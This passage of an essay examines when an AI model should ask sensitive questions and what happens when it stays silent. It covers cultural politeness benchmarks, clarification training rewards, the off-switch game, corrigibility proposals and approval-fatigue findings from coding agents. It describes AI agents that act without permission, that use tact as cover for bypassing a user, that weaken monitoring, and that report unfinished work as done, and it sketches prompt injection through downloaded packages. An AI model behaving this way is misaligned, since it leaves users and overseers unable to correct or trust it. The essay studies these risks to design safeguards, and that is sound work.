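The models' accuracy also varied with the other person's gender, though the custom was the same for men and women in these scenarios. GPT-4o replied correctly to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. The models sometimes gave a bad reason for a correct reply. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "especially given our genders".

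Further training helped a great deal. On 105 scenarios kept out of training, Llama 3 at first scored 37.2% in those where custom called for taarof. Showing it 12 worked examples raised the score to 57.6%, and training it on good replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, worked best and raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. However, GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the answers, which may have inflated this score.

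A model can therefore learn difficult manners when native speakers have said what the right answer is. But we can learn little from the test about an assistant's own questions. The model plays a student or a taxi passenger, never an assistant that has found a bill in someone's mail. It always replies to a remark, so it never has to decide whether to start a conversation. An assistant could also wrongly learn from taarof to discount a first refusal, which is often a courtesy in that custom. When a host in one scenario said, "I won't take no for an answer," a non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" An assistant should accept the first no, whatever the user's background.

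The models in that test are old, and newer ones probably do better, but nobody seems to have published taarof scores for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book from October, still relies on the 2025 figures. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly scored above 90% on a test where guessing would score 33%. But picking the right answer from a short list is easier than producing it unprompted.

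Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, tested seven small models on Persian customs and superstitions, such as the taboo on sweeping at night. They wrote two versions of each situation, one that follows the custom and one that breaks it. Gemma 3 accepted 92% of the proper behaviour but rejected only 31% of the violations. Some models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. In the one pair of models that allowed a comparison, extra training on Persian text reduced the share of violations rejected from 73% to 30%. A test that included only the proper behaviour would not have revealed these failures.

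### How models learn when to clarify

Researchers have been training models to decide when to ask clarifying questions, mostly without considering manners. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) bases the decision on uncertainty about what the user meant. The method simulates several users' answers to a clarifying question and measures how widely they vary. If two meanings are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one has a 95% chance of being right, it is only about 0.29 bits, and the model might as well assume that meaning. For example, someone who says "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. The assistant asks about the requests with the most uncertainty, up to a fixed share of the total, so the only drawback of a question in this method is that it uses up part of that allowance.

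Ordinary training may discourage useful questions. Developers usually have raters compare only the possible next replies, so raters may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer is a guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead simulated the user's response and the model's final answer. They favoured whichever first reply led the most simulated users to the answer those users wanted, and in a tie they favoured answering directly. This raised scores on factual questions by 4–5% compared with standard training. One of their models could choose whether to ask, and its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at identifying when a direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

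Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the decision to ask more directly:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear request | −0.30 | 0 |

The model also gets a reward for a correct final answer and another for getting useful information. To calculate the reward for useful information, Li and colleagues compare the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises that probability from 50% to 95%, the gain is ln(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64, which they multiply by 0.3 to get about 0.19. After training, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones.

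This reward would work badly for the widow. Nobody has told the assistant whether she wants the storage plan, so a labeller would probably mark the case as ambiguous. The assistant would then gain 0.30 for asking her on Friday night and lose 0.30 for leaving her alone.

Three other recent rewards have the same gap: they could penalise a useless question, but not a useful one that hurts the user. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unnecessary questions, so that a model doesn't learn to ask every time. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a method that asked questions was right no more often than a model that never asked (78.2% against 79.2%), so it earned a lower reward (0.486 against 0.584). *Clarify or Answer* (2026) rewards questions that are well formed, aim at the missing information and don't just repeat the user's words.

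*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such training helps real people. The researchers hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate pictures over 456 rounds, with help from either the trained or the untrained model. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90, finished sooner, and got closer to the picture. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and the researchers acknowledge that a better match doesn't establish that users were more satisfied. The simulated users also differed only in how soon they stopped answering, so the model had no way to tell a hurt user from a bored one.

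### Offence leaves little trace

A developer could add a penalty for offence to any of these rewards, but would need to know when a request had offended someone, and users often won't say. The widow may tap "yes" within seconds because she wants the message to go away, and the log will record a quick, useful answer.

Complaints can be a poor measure of how much a question hurts people. Suppose one question irritates 200 people, 20 of whom complain, while another deeply hurts 50 people, two of whom complain. A developer who trains an assistant on complaints will treat the first question as ten times worse than the second. Bereaved people may be particularly unwilling to explain themselves on a feedback form. Even staff at the bedside in the CATCH trial missed some parents' first reactions.

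Paid raters could check transcripts for offence, but a short, courteous question might look fine to them unless someone told them that the reader's husband had just died. They may also not know the custom. The non-Iranians in the taarof study got most of those scenarios wrong, and raters like them would train a model to make the same mistakes. Language models used as raters have a similar weakness. Experts who checked one for *T-FIX* (2025) found it reliable on obvious signs such as "please" and "thank you", but less reliable on indirect or cultural politeness.

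An assistant also can't learn from reactions to questions it never asks. Li and colleagues note that their information reward gives no signal when the model doesn't ask anything, which is partly why they added the fixed bonuses and penalties. With real users, there is usually no label to use instead. If an assistant stops asking bereaved people about money, it won't find out which of them would have welcomed the question. It could keep asking a few people at random, but the developer would be hurting some mourners on purpose to collect data.

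### Asking whether to ask

When an assistant can't tell whether a question is welcome, asking permission to ask it can cause the same problem. "May I ask about your husband's accounts?" already reminds the widow of her husband, and on a Saturday she may not answer that question either. A traditional Navajo user would find "May I ask what should happen if your father dies?" no safer than the question itself. If every sensitive question needs permission, then the request for permission needs permission too.

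The regress stops only at a message that doesn't offend, so the message has to leave out the sensitive part. For example, the assistant could write, "There are two household matters that can wait until next week. Do you want them now or later?" This works a little like Donderi's feelers, because it doesn't mention anyone and the user can take it up or ignore it. From the reply, the assistant can learn whether this is a good time, but not whether the subject is welcome. A vague message may also worry someone who has had a lot of bad news, and it has to be true that the matters can wait.

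### Guessing grief and faith

The assistant could instead work out the answer from what it can already read. The widow's mail contains letters of condolence, an undertaker's bill and a synagogue newsletter. From these it could infer that she is grieving and observant, and hold its questions until Sunday without first asking her anything.

She gave it access to her mail to pay bills, though, not to form a view of her faith. Its behaviour could also reveal to others what it has inferred. In *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification*, Larooij (2026) points out that a search assistant's clarifying questions can reveal what is in a private collection, even if its answers don't. An assistant's silence can also reveal private information. If a manager notices that an employee's assistant never sends anything between Friday evening and Saturday night, the manager may guess that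 the employee keeps the Sabbath.

Such inferences will also often be wrong. Suppose 2% of users keep the Sabbath strictly, and an assistant recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it will flag 18 who are observant and 49 who aren't, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags will be people like the lapsed Ms Cohen. GPT-4o's remark about men and women sharing lunch shows how easily an attempt at cultural tact can become a stereotype.

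The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats religious belief and health as special categories of data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal such things indirectly. An operator whose assistant infers from a newsletter that the widow is observant is therefore probably processing special-category data. Her bereavement isn't in a special category, but under the GDPR's ordinary rules the operator still needs a lawful basis and a definite purpose for using it. A note that she has been depressed since the funeral would count as health data. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so it covers her husband's data only where they also concern her.

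Relying on explicit consent brings back the regress, because the operator would have to ask the widow whether its assistant may infer her religion. That question is more intrusive than asking whether she wants messages on Saturdays.

### Letting users say what they want

The safest information is what users volunteer. If the widow writes "Don't raise my husband's accounts with me before April," the assistant can comply without guessing or needing a reason from her. It should still tell her once what the instruction doesn't cover, such as a deadline after which files would be deleted. But most people won't think to give such an instruction until the assistant has asked a bad question, and guessers may feel that a considerate assistant shouldn't need to be told.

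A developer can make this easier by showing everyone the same settings during setup, so nobody has to wonder why the assistant is asking them. Users could choose hours when the assistant sends nothing, including hours that move with sunset, and decide whether matters that can wait should arrive singly, in a weekly list or only in a log. Sadr and colleagues also recommend giving users control over cultural adaptation rather than making assumptions about their background. Users choose whether to provide a sunset setting, but it may still reveal their religion, so the operator has to protect it. The main problem is that people's lives change after setup, as the widow's did when her husband died. Showing everyone the same short page once a year would help a little, and nobody would need to know who has been bereaved.

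Careful wording can protect people who never change the settings. "Three subscriptions renew this week. The list is here if you want it" suits both the widow and a student with a music subscription, so the assistant doesn't have to know which of them it is addressing. This is probably the best default for matters that can wait. But some decisions are impossible to explain without naming what they concern, and no wording is right for everyone. An Iranian host may expect a guest to decline at first, which someone else may find insincere.

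An assistant can also remember how a user reacted before. This suits people whose preferences don't match any group, but the assistant has to make a mistake before it can learn from one, and reactions are hard to interpret. The widow may dismiss a message because it hurts, because she is on a train, or because she has already dealt with the plan. If the assistant takes every dismissal as a sign of pain, it may avoid all mention of money. It would do better to remember only clear statements, such as "Please stop asking about this," and to keep them on a page where she can correct or delete them. Remembered preferences should also expire, since what she can't face in the first month may be routine by the sixth.

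Together, these remedies work better than trying to infer a user's grief or faith. Neutral wording covers most users from the start, shared settings handle timing, and memory and the instructions that users volunteer handle individual needs. None of these requires a model with unusual insight into people. They will still fail some users who had no reason to expect a painful question until it came.

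### Counting both mistakes

To find out whether an assistant has learned when not to ask, researchers would have to count wrongful questions, which the user thinks it shouldn't have asked, and wrongful silences, in which it held back a question the user would have wanted. Sakhaeirad and colleagues' paired scenarios show why both are necessary. With invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 occasions for a question arise, and that users would welcome it on 700 of them:

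| Assistant | Wrongful questions | Wrongful silences |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 300 | 0 |
| Never asks | 0 | 700 |
| Chooses when to ask | 60 | 90 |

A study that counted only offence would rank the second assistant first.

The study could follow several hundred people who let an assistant run their household accounts for three months. It would include enough people who are recently bereaved, who keep a weekly day of rest or who come from cultures where direct questions are rude. Participants would report these circumstances to the researchers, who would not share them with the assistant or its operator. Half the participants would use an assistant trained only to ask informative questions, and the other half would use the same assistant with neutral wording, shared settings and an editable memory.

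Each time an assistant considered asking a question, it would record the question, the time and what would happen if nobody answered, even if it then said nothing. Whenever silence could cause a permanent loss, a researcher would decide how to reach the participant, so that nobody lost photographs because of the experiment.

At the end, participants would review a sample of the assistant's questions, including some it held back, and say whether it should have asked them each one at the time. If not, they would say whether the problem was effort, timing, pain or insult. The researchers could review one in ten of the held-back questions and count each as ten. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, they would need roughly 460 independent judgments from each group they report on, and more if each person supplied several.

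The review itself would raise painful subjects, so participants should be able to skip any subject from a general list, or go through it with an interviewer from their own community. The people who skip are likely to include those whom the questions hurt most, so the researchers should publish two sets of results, one assuming that every skipped question was wrongful and one assuming that none was. They should also report each group separately, because the assistant in the last row of the table might look good overall even if 50 of its 60 wrongful questions had gone to bereaved people.

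Finally, outside raters would judge the same questions from the transcripts. The researchers would compare the raters' judgments, and any complaints participants made at the time, with what participants said in the review. If participants objected to 60 questions in the review but had complained about only six, an operator that trained its assistant on complaints would miss nine-tenths of the questions that bothered them.

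## Does holding back questions weaken human oversight?

An assistant that learns to hold back hurtful questions also gains a respectable excuse for not checking with anyone. Suppose the widow's assistant is about to close her husband's account and expects her to hesitate if it asks. It can skip the question on the grounds that she is grieving, and an observer couldn't distinguish this from tact. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the assistant's training rewards it both for finishing jobs and for sparing people painful questions, since closing the account without asking does both.

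### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine built to help someone would let that person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an act that would be worth some amount, U, to a human. U may be negative. The human knows what it is, but the robot has only a rough idea. The robot moves first and has three options:

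- It can act at once, and the human gets U.
- It can announce the act and wait, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A sensible human allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so a robot that waits carries out only the good acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if the robot is fairly confident that the act is good.

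An assistant that can act, ask or refrain has roughly the same options, though refraining from one errand is much less drastic than switching off. But the proof depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the child switch it off. An assistant that thinks grief has clouded the widow's judgment would be treating her like the toddler.

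The proof also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. A robot with other sources of information, such as the years of mail available to the widow's assistant, might have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### Putting a price on the question

Asking carries no penalty in the original game. Suppose instead that it does carry one, such as the distress a question causes. An act has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and not acting is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, the user stops the harmful version, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, minus the penalty.

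| Cost of the question | Act | Ask | Refrain | Choice if it may act without permission | Choice if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Ask | Ask |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Act | Ask |
| 9 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Act | Refrain |

If asking would cause the user 5 units of distress, an assistant that is allowed to act without permission does so. The act is no safer than before, but the assistant now bypasses the user because asking would distress them. It switches from asking to acting at 4 units, the expected harm that the question would have prevented (0.2 × 20). Above that, greater distress never makes this assistant more cautious, so it would act without asking at 9 units and also at 900.

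An assistant that may not act without permission compares only asking and refraining. If the burden of asking is 5, it asks, because asking has a net value of 3 and refraining has a value of 0. If the burden is 9, it refrains. The assistant may therefore wait instead of asking out of tact, but it may not act without authorisation. The rule that compared the expected losses of acting, asking and refraining also needed to exclude unauthorised action.

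The restriction becomes more important as the assistant's predictions improve. If the chance of harm falls from 20% to 2%, a question prevents an expected harm of only 0.4, so the unrestricted assistant will act without asking if the question would impose almost any burden. But the widow's photographs are still hers to keep or delete, however well the assistant predicts her wishes.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a penalty for communication to a version of the game in which the robot learns from a person's past choices. A robot that was certain what the person wanted then never deferred, even to someone who always chose well. An uncertain robot still deferred if it expected the person's decision to be worth more than the penalty. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages to the robot.

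They also ran 1,000 simulations without the cost. A robot that made a single best guess about the person's tastes, without measuring how uncertain the guess was, never deferred. So a developer who adds a penalty for painful questions should be especially careful with a model that is overconfident about what users want.

### Permission that no benefit can outweigh

Researchers have tried to build this sort of restriction into an agent's goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

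1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. Any agents it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its job normally.

Nayebi proves that an agent which adds everything up into a single score can't be relied on to meet five goals: in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi's agent instead has a separate score for each goal, with weights so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. This works only if the reward for the task is limited, because a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty.

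In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar result by giving shutdown instructions strict priority over every task, so that no number of completed errands can justify ignoring one. A developer could give the same priority to "don't act on her property without permission."

Nayebi's ranking is too strict for the widow, though. The top score rewards the agent for putting its proposal to the human, and penalises it equally for acting on its own and for switching itself off. The agent has no option to leave the matter for now, so it would always ask her about the storage plan, even on Friday night. A tactful assistant needs a looser ranking that puts avoiding unauthorised action first, then lets the assistant choose between asking and refraining by weighing the drawbacks of each. Nayebi's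 proofs assume the stricter version, so a developer couldn't claim the same guarantee for the looser one. An assistant using the looser ranking would sometimes stay silent when it should have asked, but it would still never treat silence as permission to act.

### The widow's permission and the developer's oversight

An agent also has to know whose decisions it should accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It adds that the developer, operator and user may all have claims on an agent's behaviour, and that these claims can conflict.

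For the widow's assistant, much of the conflict disappears once we separate her authority from that of the operator and developer. She decides what happens to her money and photographs, and they can't give permission on her behalf. They need to know whether the assistant is working as intended for all its users and be able to stop it if it isn't, so she can't exempt it from their checks. If she tells it not to mention her husband's accounts before April, it should comply, but it has no authority to stop recording what it does with them. If it did stop, it would be making roughly the same mistake as the OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

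Most of this oversight doesn't require asking the widow anything. An operator can cap what the assistant spends, hold every deletion for 30 days before it becomes permanent, log the assistant's actions and give trained staff a stop control. All of these work while she is at synagogue. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) calls for a corrigible agent's actions to be "easy to reverse and abort, plainly visible". An assistant can meet that standard while sending her very few messages.

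Oversight of this kind can also intrude on a bereaved woman, because a detailed log of her mail would let the operator's staff read about her husband's death, her debts and her religion. The log should therefore record what the assistant did and when, without copying the letters that led to it, and staff should need a reason to look further. A log can't restore deleted photographs, so the operator also needs to limit what the assistant can do.

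This separation gives developers a practical test. Her grief can be a good reason for the assistant not to send her a question, but never for leaving something out of the log. An assistant that omits something from the log because she is grieving is evading oversight, however polite it is.

### How much protection does an approval give?

The off-switch game assumes that the person pays attention when the robot asks. Most of the evidence on this comes from programmers, because coding agents ask for approval far more often than household assistants do. It suggests that programmers pay less attention when they have to approve many things in a row, which is called approval fatigue.

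Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would review commands instead for most individual and team plans. In October, the company said it would make this the default in most of its Claude apps. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent run longer.

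The company reported that users had approved 97% of the prompts. That alone doesn't prove much, since the company acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe. A better test used 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a special environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

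The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943, hardly more than the check alone. But the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Programmers working on their own code would probably be more careful, though it's hard to say by how much.

In the worked example, a free question is worth about 4.5 instead of 8 if the user notices only 13.6% of harmful acts. Acting without asking is worth 4, so asking is barely better. The user's "yes" still authorizes the assistant to act, but it provides very little protection against a mistake.

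Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A language model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

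Other researchers have found milder signs of the same problem. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. They approved 30.1% of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also left 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code had improved and deserved less scrutiny.

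Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people will make them read the prompts.

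### Fewer questions, better questions

If people stop reading after the fiftieth prompt, an assistant that asks less often may get more careful answers. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of single steps. This suggests that they think about a plan before they agree to it, though not that they would catch 39% of dangerous plans, since people also reject plans for other reasons, such as taste. The widow might likewise give more thought to one list of household matters on a Sunday than to a dozen messages spread over the week.

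When an assistant does ask, its question has to include what the person needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that people are more or less guessing when a prompt asks only whether to allow an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned off approval, and in 31 the user had approved a command without being able to see what it would do. Similarly, "Shall I cancel it?" doesn't give the person enough information if it leaves out the photographs.

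Unnecessary questions can also lead people to give permission they don't really mean. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the widow approves five renewals in a row, she may just be tired, and the assistant shouldn't conclude she has given it standing permission.

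Standing permission that people write deliberately can be unreliable too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. It compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing rules in advance. The rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than either other method. This suggests that trying to settle everything at setup is risky, though rules about household bills may be easier to write than rules about a whole day's work.

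An automated check can also get wrong what someone has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an agent's user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A check for household assistants could make the same mistake with the widow's old instruction to cancel unused subscriptions.

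This check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. That would be very useful with a tactful assistant. If the assistant tried to close the account without asking the widow, it couldn't win approval by arguing that the question would upset her. The check would look for her permission and, if it worked properly, find none.

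### Supervising without approving each step

People can supervise an agent without approving everything it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

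That seems a reasonable interpretation, but not all the interruptions were about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also had to be watching in order to interrupt. A programmer with the agent open on a second screen can stop it within seconds, but the widow may not look at her phone for a day. A delay before anything becomes permanent would give her a similar chance to interrupt, because she or her sister could still stop it on Sunday.

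Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than making people click "OK" every few steps. But Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Instructions in a downloaded package could lead the agent to run a harmless-looking program that then steals the user's data, and Willison doesn't see how the check could prevent that.

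Willison would rather run agents without access to data and tools that can do serious harm. This suits the widow's assistant well, because if it can't permanently delete anything, it doesn't need a question or a clever check to protect her photographs. She would have to close the account herself when she was ready, which is a small inconvenience. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems.

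### When waiting does harm

A ban on unauthorised action will sometimes leave the user worse off. Suppose that, in the earlier example, doing nothing now loses 6 because a deadline is about to pass. The distress from being asked still counts as a loss of 9. If the user refuses, the 6 is lost too, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 − 9 = −2.2. Doing nothing is worth −6, so the assistant should ask despite the distress. Acting without permission would be worth 4. Obeying the ban therefore leaves the user 6.2 units worse off on average, and 10 if they can't reply before the deadline.

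Supporters of the ban should admit this. They can reply that an assistant allowed to break the ban whenever it expects a benefit would also break it when it is mistaken. They can add that standing permission can cover many of the emergencies people foresee.

The theory supports the general worry about excessive caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgments will be ineffective. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility in a single round of the game and still leave people worse off on average.

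Measurements from real products are less direct. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. That figure doesn't measure the harm the mistakes did. A blocked coding agent can usually try another method, but an assistant that lets the storage plan lapse can't try again on Sunday.

### Questions that nobody knows about

Defenders of asking by default reasonably worry about the questions that users never see. The nearest evidence on hidden omissions again concerns coding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and only 20% said they kept or checked a log of the agent's actions. These figures reflect developers' impressions, and the agents weren't omitting things out of tact. Unfinished code usually fails when somebody runs it,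 but a user may not notice that an assistant skipped a question about deleting photographs until they are gone.

Neither Nayebi's agent nor Anthropic's check would solve this. Nayebi's truthfulness score requires every statement the agent makes to be true, so an agent that says nothing gets a perfect score. Anthropic's check reviews actions the agent proposes, so there is nothing to review when an assistant neither acts nor asks.

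A separate program could instead look for deadlines in the user's mail and accounts, then compare them with what the assistant did and asked. The program would log any deadline without a matching action or question, even if the assistant hadn't mentioned it. In the widow's case, the entry might read "Storage plan: lapses Saturday, files then deleted, no question sent." If the loss would be permanent, the program should also alert someone she has named, because she may not open the log in time. It would miss deadlines that aren't in writing, but the assistant couldn't remove entries to hide that it hadn't asked.

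### A penalty that spreads

If a developer penalises an assistant for asking painful questions, the assistant may also ask fewer questions about ordinary payments and deletions, because models often apply what they learn in training more widely than their developers intended. Benavoli and colleagues' result gives a theoretical reason to worry, although their model penalises every message, whereas a careful developer would penalise only some. Raters also tend to prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, which already pushes models to ask less.

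Some evidence also suggests that models can learn to ask selectively. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A model could also behave well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises this possibility about models trained to accept shutdown.

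Developers could reduce the risk by not penalising the assistant for asking. The assistant would write down every question it needed answered, and a separate program would decide whether to deliver each one right away, reword it, or hold it until Sunday. The assistant couldn't take a step until the question about it was answered. Its training would never reward it for keeping quiet, and the widow or her sister could inspect the list of held questions. The delivery program could still misjudge the widow, but its mistakes would delay actions instead of authorising them.

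Some developers will prefer to train tact into the model itself, because a model that understands why a question hurts can probably word it better. If they penalize hurtful questions in training, they should test before release whether the penalty also makes the model less likely to ask permission on unrelated tasks. They could train two copies that differ only in the penalty and give both several thousand tasks that don't involve grief, religion or insult, such as paying invoices and clearing out old files. If the copy trained with the penalty acts without permission more often, the penalty has affected those tasks too.
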